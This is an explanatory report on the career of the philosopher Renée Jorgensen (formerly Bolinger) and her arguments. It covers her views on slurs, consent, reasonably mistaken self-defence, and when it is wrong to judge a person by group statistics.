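# Renée Jorgensen: career and philosophical work

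## Who is Renée Jorgensen, and what posts has she held?

Renée Jorgensen is a philosopher at the University of Michigan, where she is an associate professor with tenure and the Max Mendel Shaye Professor of Public Philosophy, Politics, and Economics. She works mainly in moral and political philosophy and has a long-standing second interest in the philosophy of language. Much of her writing is about what people owe one another when they have to act without knowing all the facts. For example, someone walking home at night must judge whether the stranger running up behind is an attacker, and a police department must decide where to send its patrols. Some of these judgements will be wrong, and the errors often harm someone other than the person who made them.

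Jorgensen treats this as a question of distributive justice, a phrase philosophers mostly use for the division of goods such as income and opportunity. She applies it to the risk of being harmed by someone else's mistake. The University of Michigan Board of Regents' *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2025) includes the letter in which the dean and the provost recommended her for the Shaye chair. They similarly describe her main contribution as a theory of rights based on how to divide the risks and costs of mistakes fairly. Such letters are written to praise, so their remarks about a candidate's influence deserve some skepticism. But this letter's description of her work agrees with her own abstract for *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2021), which she published under her earlier surname, Bolinger.

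### Degrees

Jorgensen has two bachelor's degrees from Biola University in La Mirada, California: a BA in philosophy (May 2009) and a BS in studio arts (December 2010), both summa cum laude. Jørgensen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), last updated on 8 July 2026, is the most complete record of what she did next and is more reliable than older pages where they disagree.

She received an MA in philosophy from Northern Illinois University in May 2012. In the university's *Alumni Spotlight*, she recalls gaining a firm grasp of symbolic logic in her first year and spending her second on her own research project, with faculty working through her writing and coaching her for conferences. Her talks from that time were on subjects far from policing or self-defence. Her October 2021 *Curriculum Vitae* lists one on vagueness (2011) and another criticising Hawthorne on "chancy conditionals" (2012).

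Jorgensen received her PhD from the University of Southern California (USC) in December 2017. Her dissertation, "Mistaken Self-Defense and Normative Conventions", covered the moral principles of self-defence in a "non-ideal" society (one that falls short of justice), according to her University of Michigan staff profile. Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher who writes on defensive force, chaired the committee. The other supervisors were Robin Jeshion, a philosopher of language; Mark Schroeder, who works on ethics and the theory of knowledge; and Seana Shiffrin, a moral and legal philosopher at UCLA. Jorgensen's 2021 CV also lists Richard John, of USC's psychology department.

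By the time Jorgensen graduated, journals had accepted three of her articles, on slurs, the right to do wrong, and racial bias in self-defence. She was a graduate fellow of the Saks Institute for Mental Health Law, Policy, and Ethics in 2015–16, and later wrote a handbook chapter on the language of mental illness. In 2015 she won the humanities award, one of the university's three for outstanding teaching assistants. In 2016 she received the Flewelling Award for philosophy graduate students and a PhD Achievement Award, which went to five of more than 3,000 doctoral students. In her last spring at the university she taught two courses on reasoning, one in propositional logic and the other in probability.

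### Canberra and Princeton

Jorgensen started her first research post shortly before her degree was official. From September 2017 to July 2019, she was a research fellow in the School of Philosophy at the Australian National University in Canberra. She worked on the moral significance of risk, in a project funded by the Australian Research Council. Her colleagues on the project were Seth Lazar, Lara Buchak, Alan Hájek, Philip Pettit, Frank Jackson and Katie Steele.

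Moral rules such as "do not kill the innocent" often read as though people knew what their actions would bring about. Such a rule doesn't directly help a driver or a surgeon, who can only make an innocent death more or less likely. It leaves open how large a chance is too large, and whether exposing a person to a risk can wrong that person even when no harm follows.

Jorgensen and Lazar organised a workshop on ethics and risk at the university in July 2018. Jorgensen, Lazar and Hájek also edited a collection, "Norms for Risk", for the journal *Synthese*, with Jorgensen as lead guest editor. Her own contribution was about using demographic statistics in decisions about self-defence. In 2019 she was a residential fellow at a summer seminar on the philosophy of statistics at Virginia Tech.

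Princeton appointed Jorgensen assistant professor in 2019, jointly in the Department of Politics and the University Center for Human Values. She and Stephen Macedo taught a lecture course on ethics and public policy to more than a hundred students. She also taught a much smaller seminar of her own, "Managing Social Risk", which she later took to Michigan. In spring 2021 she taught a graduate seminar on risk in law and society with Johann Frick and with Buchak, from the Canberra project. She presented an early version of what became her first paper on algorithms at a Princeton workshop in November 2019, during her first term.

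For part of this time she also worked part-time as a research fellow in the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy at Australian Catholic University. Her 2021 CV and the Northern Illinois page date this post to 2020–22. This report follows her 2026 CV, which gives 2020–21, because it is the later record.

Nine of the eighteen articles and chapters on Jorgensen's current list are dated 2020 or 2021, during her Princeton years, although several had appeared online before she arrived. One of the nine, the paper on reasonably mistaken self-defence, was included in the *Philosopher's Annual*, whose editors pick what they consider the ten best philosophy papers of each year.

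### Michigan

Jorgensen joined the philosophy department at Michigan in September 2021 and spent her first academic year on leave at Harvard as a joint fellow in residence at the Safra Center for Ethics and the Carr Center for Human Rights. The American Council of Learned Societies also gave her a fellowship for that year, but she declined the stipend. She turned down a residential fellowship at the National Humanities Center. On her home page, Jorgensen says that year's support made it possible to write *Rewriting Rights*, her book on reasonable mistakes, which Oxford University Press published in 2025.

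Jorgensen also received tenure that year. *Recommendations for Promotions* (McCauley and Grasso, 2025), the list of candidates put forward by the provost and the interim president, includes her under philosophy. The Regents approved the list on 15 May, and her promotion to associate professor took effect on 25 August. On 1 September she took up the Shaye chair for a renewable five-year term ending on 31 August 2030. Her home page and the Northern Illinois page are out of date and still list her as an assistant professor.

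The chair dates to December 2020 and a gift from Robert K. Shaye, which the Board of Regents connect with his commitment to justice, democracy and ethical conduct in public office. Elizabeth Anderson, a political philosopher best known for work on equality, previously held the chair from 2021 to 2025, according to Anderson's CV (2026). In March 2014, as a graduate student, Jorgensen gave a conference talk on "the specification problem" for Anderson's democratic egalitarianism.

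Jorgensen gave her inaugural lecture on 24 October 2025, according to the department's newsletter, Michigan Philosophy News' *The Grue* (2025). The University of Michigan's announcement of the lecture, *Governing Infrastructures*, describes its topic as how private technologies become systems the public depends on, and what democratic government should do about it.

Her editorial work has followed her research interests fairly closely. She has been an assistant area editor for philosophy of law at PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, since 2016. In August 2025 she became an associate editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, where she had been an editorial assistant in 2016–17, and in July 2026 she joined the editorial board of *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*. She has also served on the programme committees of two conferences on the ethics of computing. The Regents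 reported in 2025 that she had refereed nearly 100 journal submissions and five book manuscripts and sat on fourteen dissertation committees.

### Bolinger, Jorgensen, Jørgensen

Renée Jorgensen published as Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, often shortened to Renée Bolinger, until she changed her surname to Jorgensen in August 2021, the date she gives on her home page. A search under her present surname will therefore miss most of her work. The longer form heads the CV she used while at Princeton (Bolinger 2021), and the shorter one appears in *People*, a staff list from Princeton's Center for Human Values.

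The third form, Jørgensen, is a later spelling of the same surname. It does not appear on the October 2021 CV, but it heads the *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) and its 2026 successor. Usage still varies. The Regents print a plain o, and the 2025 newsletter uses both spellings in a single issue.

Library catalogues can treat "Jorgensen" in the older name as a middle name. Australian Catholic University, for instance, files the self-defence paper under "Bolinger, Renée Jorgensen", so someone browsing under J will not find it. PhilPapers, however, links its record for *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017) to an author profile under "Renee Jorgensen". A thorough search should include "Bolinger" and "Jorgensen" separately, and then "Jørgensen", since some databases do not match ø with o. "Bollinger" is also worth trying, since Women in Academia Report's *Five New Women Assistant Professors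 at Princeton University in New Jersey* (2019) spells the name with one l in one sentence and two in another.

Jorgensen asks writers to cite each publication under the surname printed on it, and to call her Renée Jorgensen when they mean the person. The paper on racial generalisations is therefore cited as Bolinger, and the 2022 paper on algorithms in criminal law as Jorgensen. The year of the journal issue doesn't reliably show which name applies. "Metalinguistic Negotiations in Moral Disagreement" went online in 2020 but didn't appear in a numbered issue until 2022, and her name changed in between. The same lag explains why bibliographies date "The Pragmatics of Slurs" to either 2015 or 2017, and the paper on racial generalisations to either 2018 or 2020. A DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to an article, avoids both problems.

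### The work, and four terms it relies on

Jorgensen's oldest line of work is in the philosophy of language, where she has written on slurs and on disputes about what moral words should mean. She also writes about rights, especially honest mistakes about consent and self-defence, and *Rewriting Rights* is part of this work. Other papers are on racial generalisations and other judgements about individuals that rely on facts about groups. Since 2019 she has also written on algorithmic prediction in policing and criminal law. These topics overlap. For example, a person who shoots a harmless stranger because of a stereotype has both made a mistake in self-defence and misused a statistic. Her University of Michigan profile also lists just war theory, though none of her publications has a title about war.

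Much of this uses vocabulary from the theory of evidence. A **credence** is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If a librarian thinks there are three chances in ten that a borrower will return a book late, the librarian's credence that the book will be late is 0.3.

**Statistical evidence** is evidence about how common a feature is in a group, used to judge one member of that group. If the librarian's credence of 0.3 is based on noticing that students return 30 per cent of their books late, and that this borrower is a student, it rests on statistical evidence. **Individualised evidence** is about the particular person or event. The usual example is eyewitness testimony, which here might come from a colleague who saw this borrower board a train for the summer with the book.

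Individualised evidence is not necessarily stronger than the other kind. The colleague may have poor eyesight, and the library's records may be excellent. Two people could even reach the same credence, one from each kind of evidence. Jorgensen has written at length about whether they would then be equally justified in acting on it.

A **reference class** is the group whose statistics someone uses to judge one of its members. Everybody belongs to many groups. The librarian's borrower is a student, but also a final-year student, a resident of a village forty miles away, and one of the library's heaviest users. If the rates of late return in these groups are 30, 15, 45 and 4 per cent, all four figures may be correct, yet each suggests a different credence about the same book, and the librarian can't work out from the figures alone which to use. Narrower groups fit the borrower more closely,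 which is a reason to prefer them, but they have fewer members, so their rates rest on less data, and a group that fits the borrower perfectly contains only the borrower.

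## What does Jorgensen argue about slurs, consent and self-defence?

Jorgensen's papers on slurs, consent and self-defence are all about actions that carry a message whether or not the person meant to send one, and about what follows when somebody else acts on that message.

### Slurs

A slur is a word that insults people as members of a group. Someone who says "Henrik is not a kraut" denies that Henrik is German but still insults Germans. The insult also remains when the word appears in "if" clauses and reports of other people's speech, and it doesn't depend on any wish to hurt. A dictionary, however, can print the same word without offending anyone. Many philosophers of language explain this pattern by treating contempt as part of the word's meaning. In *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, which appeared online in 2015, Bolinger argues that the pattern can be explained without that assumption.

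Jorgensen thinks slurs work in much the same way as ordinary rudeness. A man who addresses his lover by a formal title insults her, although the title is polite, because he chose it over the form that lovers use. Similarly, suppose it is common knowledge that two expressions refer to the same group, and that only one of them is associated with contempt for it. If a speaker knows this and is free to use either, choosing the one associated with contempt signals that he shares the contempt. Jorgensen takes her notion of a signal from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who defines it as an observable sign that changes how probable some other fact is, whether or not anyone intends it to.

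This explains why a slur still offends in a denial. Someone who denies that Henrik is a kraut still chose the word, whereas the dictionary's editor had no alternative. It also explains how slurs can become less offensive. "Boche", an old slur for Germans, has lost most of its offensiveness through disuse, though its meaning has arguably stayed the same.

Jorgensen distinguishes warranted offence, which is morally justified, from rational offence, which is justified by the hearer's evidence. When a speaker doesn't know that a word is a slur, offence is usually unwarranted, but it is still rational for a hearer who can't tell that the speaker doesn't know.

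An obvious objection is that the account requires a neutral word the speaker could have used instead, and some language might have only a contemptuous word for a group. Jorgensen replies that the offence would then have another source. Either everyone in the community shares the contempt, so that belonging to it is already evidence of contempt, or the phrase states the contempt outright. If a minority dissents, it will tend to coin a new term, and speakers will have a choice again.

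Falbo, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, still thinks the account overstates the role of neutral words. Foster, in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, compares a slur and its supposed counterpart to "chick flick" and "romantic comedy", which apply to many of the same films but are not equivalent. Jorgensen's definition says that both expressions stand for the same group, so it would need loosening if Foster is right. The mechanism could still work, because someone who calls a film a chick flick could usually have called it a romantic comedy, and choosing not to can reveal an attitude.

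### Two shootings

Jorgensen opens "Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms" (2017) with two real cases. Edmund Joubran, a shop clerk, shot and killed one of two robbers after one of them pointed a gun at him, which turned out to be a toy, and demanded cash. Anthony Simon shot his neighbour, Steffen Wong, during an argument because he believed Wong was a martial artist who could kill with his bare hands. Simon had assumed this because Wong was Asian, but Wong knew no martial arts.

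Both men were afraid and both were mistaken. The puzzle is to find a rule that clears Joubran and holds Simon responsible. The natural candidate excuses a defender whenever the evidence made it highly likely that force was necessary and proportionate. Jorgensen sees its appeal, since people under attack have to decide quickly and on partial information, but she objects to using it in a biased society. She surveys research on racial bias in the United States and concludes that the unmodified rule is unjust there, and that American law needs reform because it relies on that rule. She would prefer a modified rule about evidence, but if no modification works, she thinks the only just alternative is a strict rule that treats no mistake as permissible, even Joubran's.

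In the 2017 paper, Bolinger also suggests that society could designate certain behaviours as signals of aggression. Someone who behaved in one of these ways and was mistaken for an attacker would have no complaint against the defender, because they caused the mistake by doing something they could easily have avoided. Bolinger later acknowledged that this was a policy proposal that only hinted at its moral basis.

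### Consent and the surgeon's gamble

Jorgensen worked out part of that basis in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (Bolinger 2019). In her example, Arnold wants Beth to perform an operation that would probably improve his life but isn't strictly necessary. In an imagined world without consent, the operation is permissible only if Arnold really and stably wants it. Beth can't read his mind, and he may be wrong about his own wishes. If she operates and he turns out not to have wanted it, she has seriously wronged him and owes him compensation, so a conscientious surgeon might well refuse. Jorgensen argues that consent is valuable partly because it lets Arnold take this risk on himself.

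Jorgensen thinks most theories of consent make that impossible because they require an intention or some other inner attitude. A signed form is then only evidence of consent, and Beth takes the same risk as before. Jorgensen calls this kind of uncertainty about whether someone's rights have changed **normative opacity**.

Jorgensen bases her solution on an analogy with promising. A person who says "I promise" without meaning it has still made a promise, since promises would be useless if hidden insincerity could cancel them. She similarly allows two ways to consent. Arnold consents if he meets the conditions for sincere consent, whatever the correct theory says those are. He also consents if he communicates consent and doesn't take it back, but this doesn't give Beth permission if her best evidence suggests that he doesn't mean it.

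Not everything that looks like a yes can count. Jorgensen sets two conditions on the signal:

- **Publicity:** it must be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour communicates consent.
- **Burdens:** every member of the community must generally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue cost.

If a car owner tells his flatmate where the keys are and to feel free to borrow the car, that meets both conditions, so he can't later complain of theft on the ground that he wasn't really thinking. But suppose that, because of a mix-up, a nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and reports having watched the patient sign it, though the patient never did. The doctor's belief that the patient consented is rational and she is blameless, but she wrongs the patient by operating, because the patient did nothing to signal consent. Jorgensen calls a mistake "reasonable" only if the other person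 induced it by giving an acceptable signal, so the doctor's mistake is rational but not reasonable.

Legal theorists such as Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander, who think consent is a state of mind, can reply that Beth would at least be blameless if Arnold misled her. Jorgensen answers that Beth wants to avoid wronging Arnold, and that expecting to be excused afterwards gives her no reason to think the operation is permissible. This seems right about Beth, but Jorgensen's view is harder on people who consent by accident, like Adele, who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand in a way that counts as a bid. Jorgensen holds her to the bid unless the auctioneer can tell that she doesn't know the conventions.

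Jorgensen makes the test for consent stricter as the stakes rise, so someone could accidentally consent to lending a car but is very unlikely to accidentally consent to surgery. Flirting is a weak signal of consent to sex, and nobody may rely on it because asking is so easy. A signal given under threat doesn't count at all, since the person making the threat knows why the victim is complying.

### Who pays for a misread gesture?

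The 2020 paper on self-defence begins with another pair of cases. In the first, Alex follows Dahlia down a dark street, stops when she stops, and rushes at her in an alley. He only means to scare her, but she tasers him. In the second case, an extremely reliable source tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is an assassin. She tasers him as he comes to shake hands, but the source turns out to be wrong. Most people judge that the dignitary wrongs Alishan but that Dahlia doesn't wrong Alex. The strength of the evidence can't explain the difference, because the dignitary had excellent evidence.

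Jorgensen explains the ethics of self-defence by looking at the whole community. Real and apparent threats often look alike, so a defender may harm someone harmless or fail to stop a real attacker. If everyone relies on private judgement, the people who care least about hurting the innocent will strike soonest and be safest, while careful people will suffer more attacks. The people harmed by mistake will mostly belong to groups that others already suspect. Jorgensen thinks this distributes risk unjustly. Because people create the injustice together, they have a duty to correct it together, which requires a shared rule.

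Under the rule she proposes, a defender may respond with force to a recognised signal of aggression, such as aiming a weapon. The defender must have made a reasonable effort to get better evidence, have no evidence that undermines the signal, and use only the force that a real threat would justify. The signal must meet the same publicity and burdens conditions as in the consent paper. Someone who gives a signal that was easy to avoid can't fairly ask everyone else to give up the rule's protection, so they have no complaint. This reasoning applies to Alex but not to Alishan, who only offered his hand.

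Another of her cases shows why the choice of rule matters. On a rainy night, a woman is withdrawing cash in a motel lobby in a neighbourhood where, according to the statistics, muggers are most likely to be Black men. Avon, who is Black, hurries in, reaches into his coat and begins to pull out what looks to her like a handgun. She tasers him, but the object is his wallet.

If the rule excuses any mistake that the defender's evidence supported, it may well excuse her, and Avon gets a shock with no compensation. The rule also affects other men. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a hundred men make this gesture at the machine while reaching for a wallet, and one makes it while reaching for a gun. If customers may fire whenever they see it, they stop one robbery and injure a hundred innocent men. If they are held responsible for their mistakes, more of them will wait and most of the hundred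 will be unhurt, but the robber is more likely to succeed. Both rules allow some errors, and the choice of rule determines who bears the risk.

Jorgensen then considers what Avon could have done differently. He can't use a cash machine without reaching for his wallet. Avoiding the neighbourhood's machines would shut him out of places that others use freely, and nobody may demand that he look less Black. She adds that statistics like these often result from past injustice, which is a reason to ask fewer precautions of his group. None of these signals passes the burdens test, so the woman wrongs Avon even if her fear was rational. If he had pointed a toy gun at her, as Joubran's robber did, he would have had to bear the consequences.

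The woman thinks she saw a gun, and drawing a gun on someone is about as clear a signal as there is. But by the reasoning of the consent paper, what a person signals doesn't depend on how one observer interprets it. She could therefore believe in good faith that the rule protects her and be wrong, which is a difficulty because Jorgensen wants a rule that defenders can usually apply on the spot. Excusing her would be worse, because a rule that excused defenders for acting on whatever they thought they saw would reintroduce racial bias. Jorgensen cites experiments by Correll and colleagues in which participants mistook unarmed people for armed ones more often when the person pictured was Black.

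The legal theorist Kimberly Kessler Ferzan has a narrower view, on which people lose their protection only if they culpably appear to be attackers. The two accounts differ on someone like Aston, who follows a lone woman through a parking garage because his car is just past hers. If he never notices that he is frightening her, he keeps his right not to be tasered on Ferzan's account, but on Jorgensen's he loses it if he could easily have waited or changed his route. Jorgensen defends this harsh penalty for absent-mindedness on the ground that a defender can't see whether a stranger is malicious or only distracted.

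Her view of slurs also seems to have become stricter. In 2015 she held that speakers who use a slur out of ignorance usually don't warrant offence. By 2020 she held that a foreigner who innocently uses one is open to censure unless hearers can see the ignorance.

### *Rewriting Rights*

*Rewriting Rights* (Jørgensen 2025) brings these arguments under one problem. It treats promising, consenting and attacking someone as ways people "rewrite" their own rights, so that others may treat them in ways that would otherwise wrong them. Each produces normative opacity, meaning that others can't be sure whether the person has waived or forfeited a right.

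Jorgensen argues that individuals can do no better than follow their best evidence responsibly, but that when everyone does so, the resulting mistakes predictably injure women and Black men at disproportionate rates. Jorgensen compares the problem to safe driving. However careful drivers are, they need a common rule to settle which side of the road everyone will use, and once there is one, driving carefully includes following it. Jorgensen likewise defends a "co-operative standard" for uncertainty about rights, which relies on social signals and tries to avoid adding to existing bias.

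In *Rewriting Rights*, a short ACLS project abstract, Jorgensen goes further and calls it unjust to decide which mistakes are reasonable by evaluating individuals. She argues that the standard should come from the norms that best coordinate everyone who is trying neither to make such mistakes nor to suffer them. A court would then ask whether a defender followed an acceptable rule, as well as what they believed.

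### What if the norms are unjust?

A theory that gives social norms this much power seems to give it to bad norms too. In 1992 Douglas Husak and George Thomas used survey data to argue that women sometimes conventionally said "no" while meaning to consent to sex, and that a man who relied on this might be blameless. Some people also treat a hoodie, or being Black in a mostly white neighbourhood, as a sign of danger.

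Jorgensen replies that a norm can't change anyone's rights unless its signals pass the burdens test. If a lack of physical resistance counted as consent, a woman could refuse only by fighting, which is dangerous, and no interest in having an easy way to agree to sex could justify that. She therefore argues that neither passivity nor "no" communicates consent, whatever the local convention. The hoodie fails the test as well. Not wearing one may be easy on any one evening, but a rule against it would require some Black men to give up part of a working-class culture that they are entitled to keep.

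So people who rely on a bad norm can wrong others even if they grew up trusting it. Jorgensen thinks they should still apologise and pay compensation, but she doesn't call for criminal punishment. Somebody has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the victims makes them less secure than everyone else merely because others are more prone to trespass against them. Requiring apology and compensation for these errors also weakens the norm. For the same reason, she thinks people should reject excuses that cite a victim's short skirt, since an unanswered excuse helps establish the skirt as a signal.

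This answers the charge that her view approves whatever a society does, but it does less to address worries about who applies the test. Jorgensen argues that general questions about which sacrifices people may demand are easier to answer than questions about how to weigh one frightened defender against one victim. She may be right, but jurors who see no burden in telling young men to take their hoods down will approve an unjust signal without realising it is unjust.

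Rejecting a bad signal doesn't create a good one, and Jorgensen accepts that a better signal has no effect until people use it. Until then, a defender who makes an honest mistake where no acceptable signal exists has no protection. This is close to the strict rule that she treated in 2017 as a last resort.

Jørgensen's CV lists two conference sessions with critics of the book, one with Tom Dougherty and Alec Walen in November 2025 and one with Ferzan and Julian Jonker in February 2026. In earlier work, Dougherty holds that consent requires both an inner attitude and communicating it, so on that view a person who only appears to agree hasn't consented.

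## When is it wrong to judge a person by statistics about a group?

A statistic can be accurate and still seem a poor basis for judging one person. Between 2018 and 2021, Jorgensen published four papers on why. Her answer depends on what happens when the judgement is mistaken and on whether such mistakes keep harming the same people.

### Three cases

Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* (2022) recounts a party that the historian John Hope Franklin gave at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Franklin was one of the first Black members of this historically white club. A woman held out her coat check ticket and ordered him to bring her coat. The philosopher Tamar Gendler took the story from Franklin's memoir and concluded that the woman's guess that Franklin was an attendant fitted the evidence well, since nearly all the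 club's attendants were Black and hardly any of its members were, yet it seems the woman shouldn't have made it.

Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, compares this with two puzzles from law. In Gatecrashers, 25 people pay to enter an event, but 500 are in the stands. The 25 paid in cash and received no tickets, so nobody can find out who they are. The chance that a given spectator, such as Alfred, got in without paying is 0.95. A civil court only has to find a claim more likely than not, but it still seems wrong to fine Alfred on this evidence.

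In Buses, a bus injures Jones in a town where the Blue Bus Company runs 90 per cent of the buses. It seems wrong to hold the company liable because of its market share, even though there is a 0.9 chance that the bus was its own. If Blue Bus and its rival instead had equal fleets, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time said the bus was blue, a court could apparently rule against Blue Bus on that testimony, although the chance would be only 0.8.

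The Cosmos case is less clear-cut than the other two because Franklin was wearing a suit and the attendants wore uniforms. Jorgensen says that anyone who doubts the woman's evidence can imagine more Black attendants, making her guess that Franklin was an attendant as probable as they like. But more attendants in uniform would be little evidence that a man in a suit was one of them, and a critic could say that she simply ignored what she saw. Gatecrashers doesn't have this problem, so it is a better test of whether good statistics can be insufficient grounds for judging a person.

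### Acceptance

Jorgensen's explanation relies on **acceptance**, which means taking a claim for granted when deciding what to do and ignoring the chance that it is false. Someone who stops for groceries on the way home accepts that the shop still sells food. People have to accept many uncertain claims because they don't have time to consider every way those claims could be false.

Accepting a claim is different from having a high credence in it. A guest with a credence of 0.95 that Franklin is an attendant still considers the possibility that he isn't, and may look for a uniform. If she accepts that he is an attendant, she stops looking, and it will take more striking evidence to make her reconsider.

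Jorgensen describes two ways evidence can justify accepting a claim. One is **practical adequacy**, an idea she adapts from Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne. Suppose a person ranks the available actions by expected value, weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and then ranks them again as if the claim were certain. If the same action comes out best both times, the person's evidence is practically adequate.

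Harm to other people counts in this ranking even if she doesn't care about it. A bribe for accepting the claim doesn't count, because it has nothing to do with the results of acting on the claim. The ranking also has to cover later decisions, up to the point where she could expect to discover a mistake.

The other way is to have evidence strong enough to dismiss the possibility of error directly. Strength here differs from probability, and Jorgensen doesn't commit to one theory of it. One candidate is sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would have been different had the claim been false. If Alfred had paid, there could still have been 25 fares and 500 spectators. But if the bus had been green, the witness would probably not have called it blue. This is how testimony that makes a claim 80 per cent likely can justify a verdict when a market share of 90 per cent can't.

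### What does a wrong guess cost?

Race gave the woman at the Cosmos Club no strong evidence in this sense, so she needed practical adequacy. Some invented numbers show what that requires. Suppose there is a 0.95 chance that Franklin is an attendant. If he is, handing him the ticket saves her a wait, which is worth 1. If he isn't, the mistake costs *c*. Waiting for someone in uniform is worth 0. Handing over the ticket is then the better choice only if

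0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × *c* > 0,

which means that *c* must be below 19. If she were certain that he was an attendant, handing over the ticket would always be better. Her evidence is therefore practically adequate when *c* is below 19, and inadequate when it is above.

A single affront at a party might have a value of −5. Handing over the ticket would then have an expected value of 0.70, and the woman could accept that Franklin was an attendant. Jorgensen grants that one such mistake, taken alone, does fairly little harm. She argues that the woman is still wrong because of **patterned risk**, the risk of the same mistake falling repeatedly on members of one group.

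Many people infer low status from race, and Franklin's race was visible wherever he went, so many different people made this mistake about him over many years. A person who is repeatedly taken for staff has fewer chances to show authority and high standing, and so fewer chances to advance. Some also change how they live to avoid the mistake. Jorgensen thinks the woman has a strong moral reason not to add to this harm, and that acting against that reason makes her mistake a more serious wrong. If the pattern raises *c* from 5 to 25, the expected value of handing over the ticket falls to −0.30, so she should wait.

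Jorgensen compares the woman to one of Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers". Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that makes no noticeable difference to any victim's pain, but together they cause agony. The woman is responsible for what she adds to a practice she knows exists. Jorgensen doesn't ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as the woman does, because an eccentric inference that nobody else makes would fail that test as badly as a racial stereotype.

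This has the awkward consequence that the same guess about Franklin would be a lesser wrong in a society where nobody else made the inference. Some readers will think an insult is just as bad whether or not other people make it too. Jorgensen can reply that the guess would still be an affront, but would not contribute to a larger harm. That seems to me to explain correctly why the stereotype is worse than an isolated mistake.

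A more serious limit is that, for any fixed value of *c*, a high enough probability makes the woman's guess acceptable again. If the chance that Franklin is an attendant rises to 0.99, *c* has to exceed 99 before she should wait. Jorgensen allows that some mistakes may be so bad that no probability short of certainty is enough, but it is hard to believe that handing Franklin a coat ticket is one of them.

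Two other cases support the idea that the consequences of a mistake matter. In Hobbyist, someone reads about the Blue Bus lawsuit in bed, concludes from the company's market share that it was responsible, and goes to sleep. In Bored, a guest at the Cosmos Club wants a drink and walks towards Franklin, thinking he is an attendant. The guest knows that all attendants wear nameplates and can check for one before speaking. Jorgensen thinks both people may accept their conclusions, because the reader will never make a decision about Blue Bus and the guest risks only a wasted walk. A judge or the woman with the ticket could have the same evidence and still not be entitled to accept the same claim.

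A person's own behaviour can also reduce the burden that a mistaken judgement places on them. In another variation, Franklin goes to a Halloween party dressed as a member of staff, and a guest hands him her ticket. She is as mistaken as the woman at the Cosmos Club, but Franklin has little ground for complaint because he chose to wear the uniform. Jorgensen uses the same reasoning about avoidable signals for consent and self-defence.

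### Alex in the prison yard

The question is harder in a criminal trial, where mistakes do serious harm. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, a 2021 chapter, Bolinger imagines a hundred prisoners in a yard. Ninety-five of them attack a guard while five stand by the wall, and the security footage is too grainy to identify anyone. Prosecutors charge Alex because he was in the yard, which makes it 95 per cent likely that he took part. In a second version, one prisoner attacks the guard, and a witness who is right 85 per cent of the time identifies Alex. Only the witness's testimony seems to be enough to convict him.

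The inference from the yard to Alex is an **actuarial inference**, which uses how often people with certain features do something to judge how likely this person is to do it. Jorgensen doesn't think such inferences are defective in principle, since ordinary testimony also depends on generalisations, such as how often witnesses are right. She argues that a court may treat a question as settled only if its credence is practically adequate and resilient, meaning that new evidence is unlikely to change it much.

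Group statistics often fail the second condition. If the court learns that Alex is a pacifist, and that only 5 per cent of pacifists ever take part in assaults, the 95 per cent figure is no longer reliable. Trends can even reverse inside a group. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but women did better department by department. Their overall rate was lower because they had applied in larger numbers to the most selective departments.

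The two kinds of evidence also affect the stakes differently. If courts treat membership of a group as evidence of guilt, innocent members face a higher risk of conviction whenever they stand trial. They have a strong complaint if they can't leave the group, or shouldn't have to. Individualised evidence often results from something the accused did, which can weaken the complaint. If Alex is innocent but freely signs a confession, he has little reason to object that the court believed him.

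Jorgensen presents the chapter as extending the 2018 argument from individuals to institutions, but it also revises that argument. The main text of the 2018 paper allows strong evidence to justify acceptance without practical adequacy, although a footnote calls practical adequacy necessary. The 2021 chapter always requires practical adequacy and replaces strength with resilience. The witness can no longer help the court dismiss the possibility of error directly.

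That makes the prison yard harder to explain. On a simple expected-value rule, let convicting a guilty prisoner be worth 1, acquitting be worth 0, and convicting an innocent one be worth −*c*. The witness's evidence is practically adequate only if *c* is below about 5.7, while the evidence from the yard is inadequate only if *c* is at least 19. If the stakes alone explain both verdicts, a wrongful conviction based on the yard must be more than three times as bad as one based on the witness. I find that hard to believe about a group as temporary as the prisoners in a yard, so resilience has to explain much of the difference. It can't explain much in Gatecrashers, where no further evidence is available.

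The account is more convincing about race. Jorgensen notes that some people would accept the evidence from the yard but object if the statistic were about an ethnic group, and her theory explains the difference. The theory also applies to witnesses. If witnesses misidentify Black men more often than they misidentify other people, Black men have the same kind of complaint against relying on their testimony.

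The legal scholar Peter Tillers argued that excluding statistics for the sake of fairness is wishful thinking about the facts. Jorgensen answers that a court has to distribute the risk of wrong verdicts fairly as well as maximise the number of correct ones. She thinks this justifies a rule against actuarial evidence based on race, gender or religion. In her view, the rule would reduce accuracy only slightly, because such evidence is usually weak.

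### Crime statistics and self-defence

People sometimes cite a group's high crime rate to excuse someone who shoots a harmless member of it. *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* (Bolinger 2019) examines whether certain theories of rights support this excuse. On these theories, what people owe one another depends on their evidence. If statistics make it likely enough that a stranger is an attacker, perhaps harming him doesn't wrong him, even if he is innocent.

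A crude version of the argument starts from the assumption that Alan is as likely to be an attacker as not, so a small statistical difference settles the decision. Jorgensen points out that hardly any strangers are attackers. Many moral theories also hold that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. A better version is limited to the claim that the statistic could settle a decision that was already close. Jorgensen gives four replies to this version.

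First, the defender needs a reason to use one reference class over another. Anyone belongs to the group made up of themselves and 99 assassins, but that is no evidence of how dangerous they are. A group may be relevant if people join it because they are violent, or if being in it makes them more likely to be violent. Jorgensen argues that race meets neither condition, while gender might be relevant because some forms of aggression are taught as masculine.

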